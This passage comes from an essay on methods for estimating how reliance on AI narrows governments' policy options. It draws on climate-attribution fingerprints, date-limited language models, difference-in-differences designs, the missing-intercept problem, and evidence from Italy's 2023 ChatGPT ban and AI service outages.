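Climate scientists also study a cause that reaches everywhere. Greenhouse gases spread through the whole atmosphere, and there is no second Earth without them, so scientists simulate one. Climate models divide the atmosphere, oceans, ice and land into cells about 100 kilometres across and calculate how they change, using the laws of physics. Allan, Arias and colleagues, in *Frequently Asked Questions*, part of a 2021 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), explain how scientists use the models to separate causes. They run them with:

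- all known causes
- greenhouse gases only
- aerosols and other human causes only (aerosols are small particles, mostly from burning fuel, that cool the surface)
- natural causes only, such as volcanoes and changes in the Sun

They then compare each set of runs with the temperature record since 1850. Only the runs that include human influence reproduce the observed warming, while those with only natural causes show much less.

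A model could still match the total warming for the wrong reason, so scientists also look at where the warming occurs. Carbon dioxide warms the lower atmosphere and cools the stratosphere above it, while a brighter Sun would warm both. Scientists call such a pattern a fingerprint.

The arithmetic is simple in a case with two causes and invented numbers. Suppose that one unit of carbon dioxide warms the lower layer by 1 degree and cools the upper one by 2, and one unit of extra sunlight warms both by 1 degree. Instruments show that the lower layer has warmed by 1.0 degree and the upper one has cooled by 1.4. If *c* is the amount of carbon dioxide and *s* the amount of sunlight, then:

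*c* + *s* = 1.0

−2*c* + *s* = −1.4

The only solution is *c* = 0.8 and *s* = 0.2, so carbon dioxide caused 0.8 of the 1.0 degree of warming in the lower layer. With that layer alone, any *c* and *s* that add up to 1.0 would fit, just as any split of the common loss between AI and a recession fits the widths of the four countries. The second layer provides the second equation needed to find both values. Real studies use many more locations and allow for natural variation.

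Forster, Walsh and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* that the average temperature in 2016–2025 was 1.26 °C above that of 1850–1900, and that human activity caused 1.24 °C of this warming, with a likely range of 1.0 to 1.5 °C. They combined three methods of attribution, one of them based on fingerprints, and set the range wide enough to cover the uncertainty of all three. Greenhouse gases alone caused more than 1.5 °C of warming, but other human influences, mainly aerosols, offset part of it. AI's effects on policy space could offset each other in the same way if it helped officials find some options and led them to overlook others. The change in the width of policy space would then show only the net effect.

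Fingerprints can reveal a cause early if someone is measuring. In *Human influence on climate detectable in the late 19th century*, Santer, Solomon and colleagues (2025) estimate that scientists with accurate instruments in 1860 and today's models could have detected human influence by about 1885. They would have seen it in the cooling of the upper stratosphere, where the signal is strong and natural variation looks quite different. With measurements from only the middle latitudes of the Northern Hemisphere, they could have detected it by 1894. A similar thought experiment, *The emergence of human influence on the ozone layer by the 1960s*, found that accurate measurements from 1950 would probably have revealed human damage to the ozone layer by 1957. Scientists first reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985. Both estimates are best cases because they assume perfect instruments from the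 start.

### Three things politics lacks

Climate scientists can attribute changes in the climate to carbon dioxide because physicists understood how it traps heat long before they could measure its effect on the climate. In 1967, a simple climate model predicted that rising carbon dioxide would warm the lower atmosphere and cool the stratosphere, and weather balloons and satellites later recorded both changes, according to *Exceptional stratospheric contribution to human fingerprints on atmospheric temperature*. No theory of government has passed a test like that. A political scientist could simulate 190 governments with and without AI, but the result would only repeat an assumption about the size of the effect that AI has on all of them, which can't be measured by comparing governments.

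Climate scientists also have tree rings and other evidence going back 2,000 years. Natural variation accounts for between −0.23 and +0.23 °C of the temperature change since 1850, compared with about 1.1 °C of total warming by the time of the IPCC's report. Allan and colleagues add that natural variation can hide or exaggerate the human effect over a couple of decades or less. Nobody knows how much the width of a government's policy space varies in an ordinary decade, so nobody can say whether losing ten options would be unusual.

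A distinctive pattern may be easier to find in politics. Debt should close expensive options regardless of how well officials know them, while AI systems that leave options out should close unfamiliar ones regardless of cost. Researchers could sort the 100 options by familiarity and cost, then watch the cheap, unfamiliar ones. If these closed in country after country after 2023 while equally cheap, familiar options stayed open, debt would be a poor explanation.

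Other causes might leave the same pattern, however. A ministry that cuts staff may also stop studying unfamiliar ideas, and a minister frightened by a recession may prefer a familiar tax. Fear of losing access to AI would leave a different pattern, because governments would avoid options that might anger the US government or an American company. But the threat of American tariffs could make them avoid many of the same options. The fingerprint of carbon dioxide is convincing because scientists know what other causes of warming would do to the stratosphere. Researchers would similarly need to know how staff cuts, recessions and tariffs affect each type of option, and they could learn some of this from periods before AI.

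Even a well-tested fingerprint needs institutions to defend it. *Modeled and Observed Stratospheric Temperature Changes* (Santer, Solomon and colleagues, 2026) rebuts a US Department of Energy report that denied the stratospheric fingerprint was visible in the data. Forster and colleagues warn that political and funding decisions threaten some of the measurements their work depends on. A record of policy space would depend on the governments it describes, which may not want to publish it.

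### Forecasts, experts and bounds

Without a reliable model, researchers could at least publish their forecasts before they know the outcome. In the pandemic example, the estimated loss was 0 options using one set of years and 26 using another. A researcher who chooses the years after seeing the data can greatly change the estimate, perhaps without meaning to.

The IPCC's 1990 projections depended on future emissions, which nobody could know, so scientists later checked them against what happened, adjusting for the difference between assumed and actual emissions. By that test, the projections were right. Researchers could test predictions about policy space in the same way. In 2026 they could publish a formula that predicts each government's width in 2031 from interest rates, economic growth and defence spending, then enter the real values once they are known. Unlike a fixed number, the formula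 wouldn't fail because of an unexpected recession.

Such a forecast would start from a world that already uses AI, so it could show whether width falls further as reliance grows, but not what governments had already lost by 2026.

Expert judgement can reach further back. Researchers could ask former officials individually which options would be open today if governments had never adopted AI, and get a low, a central and a high estimate from each. They could also ask questions they can check against archives, such as which options a ministry considered in 2012, and give more weight to people who answer these accurately. But nobody can check the answers to the main question, and experts who read the same newspapers may make the same mistake, which averaging their estimates doesn't remove. Officials who retired before 2022 have an advantage because they left before they could get used to governing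 with AI.

Researchers could also calculate bounds, the highest and lowest values that the evidence allows, instead of a single number. Suppose a government's width was 60 in 2022 and is 40 in 2026, out of 100 options. With no assumptions, the width without AI could be anything from 0 to 100, so AI's effect could be anywhere from opening 40 options to closing 60. If historical evidence suggests that debt, inflation and rearmament together closed between 5 and 15 options, then the width without AI would be between 45 and 55, and AI closed between 5 and 15 options.

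By this calculation, a sceptic who says AI had no effect has to believe that the other events closed all 20 options, so the argument is now about whether they could have. For projections, Cho similarly recommends that a researcher who claims an effect argue that the plausible paths without the cause are limited enough to rule out zero effect.

Bounds are only as reliable as the limits researchers assume. Cho's range widens with the length of the projection, but it covers only uncertainty about how the old trend would have continued, not a new event that breaks it. Several such events have happened in politics since 2020, so a range for AI's effect that accounted for them might include zero for many years. It could still rule out claims of extreme effects in either direction.

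### Language models with a cut-off date

Some researchers are trying to recreate the past by training language models only on text from before a chosen date. In principle, such a model could show which policies an adviser would have suggested before AI systems became common.

Telling a current model to forget what happened later doesn't work. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026), researchers told models to forecast the 2024 US presidential election using only what people knew before January 2023. The models kept implicit knowledge of later events, such as Joe Biden's withdrawal, and every attempt to remove such knowledge failed. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports the same weakness, especially when later knowledge is only indirectly related to the question. A model asked to advise a finance ministry as if it were 2019 might therefore suggest a windfall tax on energy companies because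 several European governments introduced one in 2022.

Tests in finance show how a model's knowledge of later events can mislead. *DatedGPT* (2026) compared trading strategies based on models' readings of news headlines. One version of each strategy used only models trained before the headlines appeared, and the other used later models that might already have learned what happened next. With the later version, the return rose from 28.3 to 33.0 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) for one model and from 29.6 to 32.7 for another. A third model, ChronoGPT, showed no such increase, but its results were poor in both versions. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025), which introduced ChronoGPT, found only a modest advantage from later knowledge.

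Several groups have now trained models from scratch on old text:

| Model | Training text | Size (billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| talkie | English text from before 1931 | 13 |
| TypewriterLM | text up to 1913 | 7.24 |
| TimeCapsule | literature, periodicals and parliamentary records, 1800–1875 | not stated |

Old text is scarce because researchers have to scan and transcribe it. Newer AI-based transcription tools can insert present-day ideas and facts into old documents, so talkie's developers used conventional text recognition. The same problem arises when researchers train a model to answer questions, since they often use examples written by a current AI. TypewriterLM's developers took the answers directly from historical documents, according to *A Language Model from 1913* (2026).

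These models appear to reflect their periods. *TimeCapsule* (2026) reports that its model kept the prejudices of the time about empire and gender. Those prejudices are a reason not to use the model for advice, but a baseline should include the blind spots of its period.

A date-limited model may also give worse answers for reasons unrelated to its cutoff date. *Introducing talkie* compares talkie with a model of the same design trained on recent web text. The modern model did better on knowledge questions, and removing questions that made no sense in 1930 closed only about half of the gap. If a model limited to 2019 suggested fewer tax options than a current one, part of the difference might come from lower-quality training text.

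Such a model also lacks information about events after its cut-off. Talkie's developers calculated how improbable short descriptions of later events were under their model. According to Boing Boing's *Talkie is an AI language model trained only on pre-1931 texts*, the descriptions became more improbable after the cut-off, particularly for events in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. A model trained on text up to 2019 would have no information about the pandemic or the war in Ukraine, so researchers would have to describe both in the request.

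No published test seems to have asked a date-limited model for policy options. A good test could use a series of models that differ only in their cut-off dates. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) uses such a series for financial forecasting. Researchers could give models limited to 2016, 2019, 2022 and 2025 the same tax brief for Portugal that would be used to compare American and Chinese models. Comparing the 2016 and 2019 models would show how fast suggestions change without chatbots. If many more options disappeared between 2022 and 2025 than between 2016 and 2019, AI would be one possible cause, alongside everything else that changed what people wrote in those years.

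The results would apply only to options that officials overlook. A model risks nothing by suggesting a land tax, so its answers don't show which options a ministry avoids for fear of losing access to AI or investment. A model trained only on text up to 2019 may also favour common ideas, as current models do. Researchers could check this by comparing its suggestions with what ministries considered in 2019, but only if the records survive.

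## What can differences in the degree of reliance still show?

Governments rely on AI to different degrees, and some are increasing their reliance faster than others. Economists often study causes that reach everyone in different amounts, such as petrol taxes, which every American state levies at its own rate. Their methods compare more exposed units with less exposed ones, so they don't need an unexposed group. None of the studies below is about AI in government, so they apply by analogy. For governments, the methods would mostly measure a relative effect, the part of a loss that differs between governments because their reliance differs.

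### Switchers and stayers

de Chaisemartin, D'Haultfœuille and colleagues (2022), in *Difference-in-Differences for Continuous Treatments and Instruments with Stayers*, compare units whose exposure changes (switchers) with units whose exposure stays the same (stayers). A switcher's counterfactual comes from stayers that started at the same level. For policy space, the formula would be:

effect per unit of reliance = (switcher's change in width − average change in width among stayers with the same starting reliance) / switcher's change in reliance

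Suppose a government raises its reliance from 0.4 to 0.7 and its width falls from 40 to 30. Over the same period, governments that stay at 0.4 lose an average of 4 options. The effect is (−10 + 4) / 0.3, or −20 options per full unit of reliance. This calculation subtracts the 4-option loss, whether a recession or AI caused it.

The shared starting level matters because the effect of AI may grow with time. A ministry whose reliance has stayed at 0.8 for three years may keep losing options as its analysts retire, while one that has stayed at 0.1 loses none. Using the first as the baseline for a government that started at 0.1 would make the estimated loss too small.

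The method rests on three main assumptions:

- Parallel trends: if the switchers had not changed their reliance, they would have lost as many options on average as stayers with the same starting level.
- No anticipation: a government's width doesn't depend on how much it will rely on AI later.
- No delayed effects: width depends on current reliance, not on past reliance.

Researchers can partly check the first assumption by comparing how the two groups' widths changed before the switch. The third assumption is doubtful for governments, since analysts who leave don't come back when a contract ends. An extended version of the method allows for delayed effects up to a fixed number of periods.

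De Chaisemartin and colleagues applied the method to petrol taxes in American states from 1966 to 2008. When they gave larger tax changes more weight, higher taxes clearly reduced consumption and raised prices. When they weighted every change equally, the estimates were similar but nearly three times less precise and could not rule out zero effect. An alternative that allows delays of any length was about ten times less precise.

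A state can leave its petrol tax unchanged for years, so the data contain plenty of stayers, the units whose treatment doesn't change. Reliance on AI may rise in every government every year, leaving no stayers. De Chaisemartin and colleagues discuss a similar problem with temperature, which never stays exactly the same. Researchers can count days above a threshold instead, but they then assume that other changes in temperature don't matter. With AI, they could treat any government whose reliance rose by less than 0.05 as a stayer. If the true effect is a loss of 20 options per unit of reliance, this ignores a loss of at most one option. If the first small uses of AI cause most of the loss, it ignores much more.

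Comparing ministries by the share of their staff who use AI has the same drawback. *Difference-in-Differences Estimators of Intertemporal Treatment Effects* (2020) covers groups that were already partly exposed when the data began. In that case, only groups whose exposed share stays constant can serve as a baseline, and "such groups may not exist".

### Heavy users and light users

Without stayers, researchers can still divide the difference in losses between two groups by the difference in how much their reliance rose. This is how the four-country example produced its slope of 20. *Fuzzy Differences-in-Differences* (2015) analyses this ratio for cases where exposure changes in both groups. Besides parallel trends, the ratio requires the effect to be the same in both groups and constant over time for those already exposed. The four countries meet these conditions because the example gave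 them all the same rule.

Governments may not all lose the same number of policy options per unit of reliance on AI. Suppose governments with large civil services go from no reliance to 0.8 and lose 8 options, because their staff catch most omissions, while governments with small civil services go from no reliance to 0.4 and lose 12. The heavier users lost 4 fewer options with 0.4 more reliance, so comparing the two groups makes AI seem to add 10 options per unit of reliance, even though every government lost options.

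*Difference-in-Differences with a Continuous Treatment* (2021) calls this error selection bias and names the assumption that rules it out "strong parallel trends". Roughly, the assumption is that the light users would have lost as many options on average as the heavy users if they had relied on AI as much. Records from before AI can't test this, because it concerns the effect of AI at a level of reliance that the light users never reached.

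Using more countries in a regression with country and period effects doesn't solve the problem, because the estimate is a weighted sum of many effects, and some of the weights can be negative. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille (2021), in *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, report a re-analysis of a study of local newspapers and voter turnout in American counties. The published estimate was that one more newspaper raised turnout by 0.26 percentage points. It combined 10,077 effects, 4,605 of them with negative weights, so it could be misleading if newspapers mattered more in some elections than in others.

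Light users are also a poor baseline, partly because many of them are poorer, smaller or under sanctions. Suppose higher interest rates close 6 options for light users, whose reliance is 0.2, but only 2 for heavy users, whose reliance is 0.8 and who borrow more cheaply. AI closes 12 more options for the heavy users, but the observed gap is only 8, so the estimated slope is about 13 options per unit of reliance instead of 20.

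Second, ministries may rely more on AI because they have lost capacity. Suppose two ministries both start with a reliance of 0.2. One loses a third of its analysts, which closes 6 options, and raises its reliance to 0.5 to cover their work, which closes another 6. The other changes nothing. Comparing the two gives a slope of 12 / 0.3 = 40, double the true slope of 20. Checking earlier trends would expose the problem if the staff cuts began years before the AI contract, but not if both happened in the same year.

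Ghanem, Sant'Anna and Wüthrich (2022), in *Selection and parallel trends*, show which ways of selecting into exposure are compatible with parallel trends. The less researchers assume about why governments adopt AI, the more they must assume about how width would have developed over time. Asking ministries why they bought AI would therefore provide useful evidence.

Third, spillovers reach light users, so comparing them with heavy users leaves out part of AI's effect. Minton and Mulligan suggest a partial remedy when spillovers weaken with distance. Suppose half the governments in one region rely on AI completely and lose 30 options, non-users in the region lose 10, and non-users in a remote region lose none. The 10 must then be a spillover. If users also lose 10 to spillovers, they lose the other 20 through their own use. If the spillover grows in proportion to the number of users, it would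 be 20 if the whole region adopted AI, and each government would lose 40. But a government too remote to read what other governments publish is probably unusual in other ways, and international organisations reach nearly all governments.

Even when every assumption holds, comparing more and less affected groups gives only the difference between the effects on them, as Shahn and Hatfield (2025) show in *Generalizing Difference-in-Differences to Non-Canonical Settings*. They discuss a study of childhood vaccination before and after the COVID-19 pandemic, which reached every country. Vaccination fell by 1.14 per cent in countries with poor health coverage relative to countries with good coverage. If vaccination would have changed equally in both groups without the pandemic, this figure is the difference between the pandemic's effects on the two groups. The pandemic could have reduced vaccination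 by 1 per cent in countries with good coverage and 2.14 per cent in countries with poor coverage, or by 10 and 11.14 per cent.

### Governments that haven't adopted yet

When governments adopt AI at different times, those that haven't yet adopted it provide a baseline until the last one does. The loss to a government that adopted AI in 2025 is its change in width since 2024 minus the average change among governments that still hadn't adopted it. *Improved Inference for CSDID Using the Cluster Jackknife* (2026) distinguishes late adopters from units that never adopt. Adding late adopters to the baseline may make the estimate more precise, but only if they don't change their behaviour in anticipation of adopting. The estimate includes any growth in the effect while other governments wait to adopt, but omits any spillover to them.

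The standard regression makes a further mistake because it also uses governments that already have AI as a baseline for those just adopting it. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille call these "forbidden comparisons". In this invented example, nothing except AI affects the widths, and the loss grows with time:

| End of year | Early adopter (starts 2025) | Late adopter (starts 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 60 | 60 |
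| 2025 | 55 | 60 |
| 2026 | 40 | 55 |

In 2025, the early adopter loses 5 options and the late adopter loses none, so the first comparison correctly gives −5. In 2026, the late adopter loses 5 and the early adopter loses another 15, so the second comparison gives −5 + 15 = +10. The regression averages the two and gives +2.5, as if AI had opened 2.5 options, although it closed 20 in one government and 5 in the other.

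Newer methods avoid this error by leaving out the second comparison. They still need an adoption date for each government, and there may not be one. A ministry might sign its first AI contract in 2026 after its officials had secretly used ChatGPT for three years.

### Exposure from before AI

If reliance responds to staff cuts, researchers could replace it with a measure that AI could not have influenced, such as an exposure score based on each ministry's characteristics in, say, 2019. The score could include the ministry's working language, because the first chatbots worked much better in English than in languages with little text online. It could also include the ministry's mix of tasks, because a ministry that mostly summarises and drafts documents has more use for a chatbot than one that inspects bridges. Nobody appears to have published such scores for ministries.

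Economists use the same idea to study American military spending. A national build-up raises spending more in states with a larger defence industry, so researchers can multiply each state's past share by the national total. According to *Estimating the Missing Intercept* (Matthes, Nagasaka and Schwartzman, 2025), this method requires that exposure differ between states and be unrelated to how strongly states respond to other national events.

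For AI, a ministry's predicted reliance would be its exposure score multiplied by worldwide AI use. Suppose ministries with high scores reach a reliance of 0.7 and lose 24 options, while those with low scores reach 0.4 and lose 18. Dividing the difference in options lost, 6, by the difference in reliance, 0.3, gives 20, the correct slope. A ministry that bought AI because it had lost staff after 2019 would not distort the result, because its score was already fixed.

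The second condition is harder to meet. Ministries that work in English read many of the same newspapers and often share legal traditions, so an idea that falls out of favour in London or Washington may disappear from all of them even without AI. Finance ministries do a lot of drafting and are also the first affected by a debt crisis. Comparing ministries within one government would remove differences in national wealth, but spillovers would be strong, since a finance ministry that rules out a new benefit also rules it out for the welfare ministry.

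*Early life exposure to measles and later-life outcomes* (2023), which uses the introduction of a vaccine, measures exposure with two components and considers selection bias separately for each. A score that combined language and task mix would need the same treatment. The study also notes that researchers usually can't test the strong parallel trends assumption.

Any such measure will weaken over time. As models improve in languages such as Lao and Amharic, a ministry's working language will predict less about whether it uses them.

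### From regions to a nation

A reliable relative effect still has to be converted into a total, and a well-known study of trade with China shows how that can go wrong. Economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson (2013) found that American regions facing more competition from Chinese imports lost more manufacturing jobs than regions facing less. To get a national figure, they multiplied the regional estimate by the country's total exposure to Chinese imports. They concluded that import competition explained a quarter of the decline in US manufacturing employment over the period.

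*From Cross-section to Aggregates*, a set of lecture slides by the economist Benjamin Moll, uses this figure to explain the missing intercept. Moll writes the outcome in a region as:

*y* = *α* + *βx* + *γX*

Here *x* is the region's own exposure and *X* is the average exposure of all regions. Comparing regions gives *β*, but the national effect of exposure is *β* + *γ*. Multiplying *β* by total exposure therefore gives the correct national total only if *γ* is zero.

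Suppose that each extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker reduces a region's manufacturing employment by 1 per cent relative to other regions. Average imports rise by $2,000 per worker, and manufacturing employment falls by 8 per cent nationally. The regional estimate implies a loss of 2 per cent, a quarter of the decline. But laid-off workers also buy fewer goods from other regions. If this reduces manufacturing employment in every region by another 0.5 per cent per $1,000, the national loss is 3 per cent, or three-eighths of the decline. If workers instead move to less exposed regions and find factory jobs there, and this adds 0.5 per cent per $1,000 everywhere, the national loss is 1 per cent, or an eighth.

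All three cases produce the same regional data. Moll claims that the published figure depends on strong assumptions, not that it is wrong. Estimates of lost policy space carry the same risk. In the four-country example, this kind of scaling gave a loss of 10 options when the true average was 20. Moll guesses that no general solution exists and that each application will need its own.

### Borrowing the missing part

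Economists who want the common effect have to bring in evidence from elsewhere. Wolf combined household comparisons with evidence on government purchases to estimate the effect of the cheques sent out in 2008. According to the household studies he used, people spent about 50 cents of each dollar at once and 20 cents in the next quarter, which was about 1.5 and then 0.6 per cent of all consumption. An increase in government purchases can reveal the wider effects if it meets three conditions:

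1. It raises demand by the same amount over the same period.
2. The government finances it in the same way.
3. It happens in the same economic conditions, including the same response from the central bank.

Most estimates show that such purchases raise output about one for one and barely change private consumption, so Wolf put the missing intercept at about zero.

Wolf then simulated economies that broke his assumptions, for example by letting households and the government buy different goods. Nearly all the errors made the total effect look too large. He therefore treats the result as an upper limit, which is close to the true effect if the extra spending is brief and little of it goes abroad.

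According to *The Missing Intercept in Cross-Regional Regressions* (Wolf 2019), comparing regions instead of households needs one more correction, because a regional estimate includes spillovers within each region but leaves out those that reach the whole country. Similarly, a comparison of the European Union with South-East Asia would include what EU governments copy from each other but leave out what all governments copy.

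Matthes and colleagues estimate the relative and the common effect together. In military spending, the method works roughly as follows:

1. Earlier research provides a pattern. A national build-up raises spending in Virginia more than in Wisconsin by a known amount, and raises Virginia's relative output accordingly.
2. Researchers look for that pattern in every year's data. The more strongly it appears, the larger the build-up must have been that year.
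3. They compare the whole country's output in years with large and small build-ups.

Comparisons between states suggested that an extra dollar of military spending raised a state's output by $1.43 relative to other states. Annual national figures alone put the effect on the whole country anywhere from −$0.33 to $5.71. Matthes and colleagues started from earlier research, which they summarised as $0.80 with a 90 per cent range of $0.38 to $1.55. After they added the state data, the estimate was $0.91, with a range of $0.46 to $1.41. The state figure of $1.43 is just above that range, so applying it to the whole country would probably have overstated the effect. But the new estimate rests mostly on the earlier research, and Matthes and colleagues accept that 40 years of annual data added little.

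Matthes and colleagues learned more about the stock market from quarterly figures for more than 2,500 counties. An earlier study had compared counties and used an economic model to calculate a minimum national effect of rising share prices on employment, assuming that the central bank didn't respond. That minimum was 1.29 on the study's scale, and the joint method gave 2.67. For total wages, the joint estimate was 1.67, well below the model's minimum of 3.23. Matthes and colleagues attribute this gap to the central bank's response.

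Like the method of Hahn and colleagues, this one works best for shocks that recur. For a single wave of AI adoption, some information might come from uneven growth, as a variation on the four-country example shows. Average reliance still rises to 0.5 over three years, and the intercept is still a loss of 10:

| Year | Rise in average reliance | Common loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 |
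| 3 | 0.25 | 3 |

Reliance did not rise in the second year, so something else, such as a recession, probably closed those 4 options. AI would then account for the other 6. But if AI closes options a year after governments adopt it, some or all of the 4 could be the delayed result of the first year's rise. Three years are too few to tell these explanations apart.

### What could stand in for AI?

To follow Wolf, researchers would need an event that closes policy options for some governments for a reason unrelated to AI, and would then count the options other governments drop. Court rulings could be such events. In 1995 Germany's constitutional court ruled against the country's wealth tax in its existing form, and Germany has not levied the tax since 1997. Finland and Sweden abolished theirs about a decade later, but they may have had their own reasons, so this case alone proves little. Courts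 have closed many options in many countries, though, and researchers could check whether neighbours became more likely to drop an option after each ruling.

Wolf's three conditions suggest that the rulings should affect the same kinds of options as AI does, in a similar number of countries and in similar economic times. Probably no rulings would match closely. A ruling is public and comes with arguments that officials elsewhere can borrow, whereas an AI system leaves an option out of a briefing without comment. Rulings would therefore probably overstate the spillovers from such omissions. Spillovers that depend on fear of a provider would need a different stand-in, perhaps past trade sanctions that led other countries to give up a policy before anyone threatened them.

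In the four-country example, outside evidence of this kind could divide the intercept loss of 10 options between the recession and AI. Suppose governments lost an average of 4 options in earlier recessions of similar depth, which leaves 6 for AI. Suppose also that in the court cases, every 10 options governments lost for domestic reasons led to a further common loss of 6. The average country lost 10 options through its own reliance on AI, so the court cases give an estimated common loss of 6, which matches the remainder. If that estimate had been only 1, then 5 options would remain unexplained, and researchers would have to look for another cause or doubt one of the estimates.

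## What do bans, outages and withdrawals of AI reveal?

AI sometimes becomes unavailable for hours or weeks because a regulator bans a chatbot, a server fails or a government orders a company to withdraw a model. If officials behave differently during that time, the difference may show how AI affects them when it is available. This evidence would be more direct than evidence from court rulings and past recessions, which can only stand in for AI.

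Lukes proposed this kind of evidence for power in general. He thought it "highly instructive (though not conclusive)" to observe people in "abnormal times", when the power over them is absent or weaker. He took one example from the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci, who wrote that a church keeps its followers by constantly repeating its teachings, and that the Church suffered "incalculable" losses when the French Revolution cut it off from its followers. Lukes's own example was the Czechs in 1968, when their communist government loosened its control for several months.

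Gramsci's example is ambiguous because revolutionary governments also persecuted priests, so some people who stopped going to Mass may have feared the new rulers. An interruption of AI also puts pressure on officials, who lose a tool in the middle of their work and still have to meet their deadlines.

None of the studies below observed policy officials, so they apply to policy space only by analogy.

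### A month without ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority announced that ChatGPT violated privacy law, and OpenAI cut off users in Italy until 28 April. The decision surprised almost everyone, so few could have prepared for it. Neighbouring countries kept access and could serve as a baseline.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, studied Italy's ban on ChatGPT by comparing over 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France who used GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. Among programmers in Italy who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of releasing a new version of a program on a given day fell by about half in the first two working days of the ban, and then recovered. Only 2.4 per cent of programmers made such a release on an average day, and total activity on the site did not change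 significantly.

A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced that paper with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covered more than 36,000 programmers, added Spain to the comparison and found no significant effect on overall output. Programmers who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later were about 10 per cent more likely to do some productive work in the first two working days of the ban, and project owners accepted more of the changes they proposed. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving these less experienced users faulty code or distracting them. Experienced programmers resolved slightly fewer reported problems.

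A third study, *Beyond Code* (2025), found that Italian developers' productivity fell by 6.4 per cent during the ban and then returned to its earlier level.

These results differ partly because the researchers measured different things over different periods. A study of ministries would also have to choose what to measure and for how long. During a ban, a ministry might produce as many briefings as usual but cover fewer or more options in each.

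Many Italians also kept their access to AI. Google searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, jumped after the ban. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, still worked. Kreitmeir and Raschky say that Google's chatbot Bard also worked, but other researchers report that Google didn't launch it in Europe until July.

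When some users find a way round a ban, its average effect understates the loss to the rest. If average output falls by 4 per cent and 60 per cent of users lose nothing, the other 40 per cent must have lost 10 per cent on average.

Share prices reacted too. In *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023) sorted listed Italian firms by how much of their work ChatGPT could do. During the ban, shares in more exposed firms did about 9 per cent worse than shares in less exposed ones, in a comparison that also used similar firms elsewhere in Europe. The value of the Italian market as a whole didn't change significantly. The researchers say they could not accurately estimate what the market would have returned without the ban, which is the missing intercept problem again.

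The shares of exposed firms did not rebound in the two months after ChatGPT returned. Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that the ban may have damaged investors' confidence, partly by leaving them unsure how Italy would regulate AI in future. If so, an interruption can still affect people's expectations after it ends.

Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2025) later studied work closer to a ministry's. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* compared financial analysts in Italy with foreign analysts who covered the same firms. During the ban, the Italian analysts issued fewer forecasts than the foreign analysts, and their reports showed fewer signs of AI use. Forecasts also became less accurate. Researchers could study officials the same way, for example by comparing how Italian and French ministries prepared for negotiations on the same European law.

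### Hours without an assistant

Bans are rare, but outages are frequent. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled a register of 5,868 incidents at 30 providers between January 2025 and October 2026. Of these, 709 lasted between one hour and one day and affected services that developers use at companies that make their own models. Anthropic had 303 of them, OpenAI 175 and nine Chinese companies 96.

Wu used the register to study people who write automated trading programs for the Ethereum blockchain. The table compares the number of accounts that released a new trading program after an eight-hour outage with the usual number.

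| Day | Accounts releasing a program (% of usual) |
|---|---|
| Day of the outage | 67 |
| One day later | 82 |
| Two days later | 66 |
| Three days later | 123 |

Over the four days, releases were about 15 per cent below normal, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.1 to 31 per cent, so much of the drop in the first three days may have been releases that were only delayed. Programs that were already running traded as usual, so anyone who looked only at trades would have concluded that the outages had no effect. An outage might similarly delay a ministry's new briefings while the tax office goes on collecting existing taxes.

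Stock traders also seem to rely on AI. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) found in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* that people traded less during ChatGPT outages, especially in the shares of firms that had just released news. Lee reports in *Accounting for AI in the stock market* that trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange fell by about 6 per cent during eight major outages between February and August 2023. Cheng told Lee that big institutions now use several AI tools, so he doesn't expect the failure of one to shut down the market.

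Outages of a single provider may become less informative if users can switch to another. *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?* (LeCompte, 2026) summarises a March 2026 paper by Lu, Xu and Vulicevic that uses outages of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. But switching isn't always immediate. In Wu's data, the number of new trading programs on Ethereum still fell to 68 per cent of its usual level during hours when OpenAI's services were down.

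The similarity of investors' trades is the outcome most like a narrowing of choice. In *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding*, He (2026) used 21 full ChatGPT outages during US trading hours in 2023 and 2024 to test whether the chatbot leads small investors to trade alike. If their trades become more varied during outages, ChatGPT probably makes them more alike the rest of the time. He concludes that AI causes this herding and that it adds a new risk for the market as a whole.

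Researchers could compare briefings from different ministries in the same way, but the timing is a problem. An investor decides in minutes, while a budget takes months, so a ministry that loses its chatbot for an afternoon will probably just wait.

### Sites in Russia and China

Researchers have used countries that have never had official access to ChatGPT as a baseline. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compares Stack Overflow, a public website where programmers ask and answer questions, with its Russian-language version, the Chinese site Segmentfault and two mathematics forums. ChatGPT was officially unavailable in Russia and China, and at the time it was poor at mathematics.

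Posts on Stack Overflow fell from about 60,000 to 40,000 a week in the six months after ChatGPT's release. Activity was about 25 per cent lower relative to the comparison sites by the end of that period, and 15 per cent lower on average over the six months. The researchers call the 25 per cent a lower bound because some Russian and Chinese programmers reached ChatGPT through VPNs and the comparison sites probably lost posts too.

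The missing posts also affect people who don't use AI, because nobody else can read an answer that a programmer got in a private chat. This kind of spillover could cause a common loss of policy options, and a temporary ban would not undo it. A programmer in Italy who lost ChatGPT in April 2023 had to go back to a Stack Overflow that had fewer new answers.

The result doesn't hold everywhere. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) looked at Reddit forums where people ask factual questions that a chatbot could answer. Its 95 per cent interval rules out a fall in help-seeking of more than 3.4 per cent. If two websites can differ this much, neither is a good guide to how far ministries have stopped consulting people.

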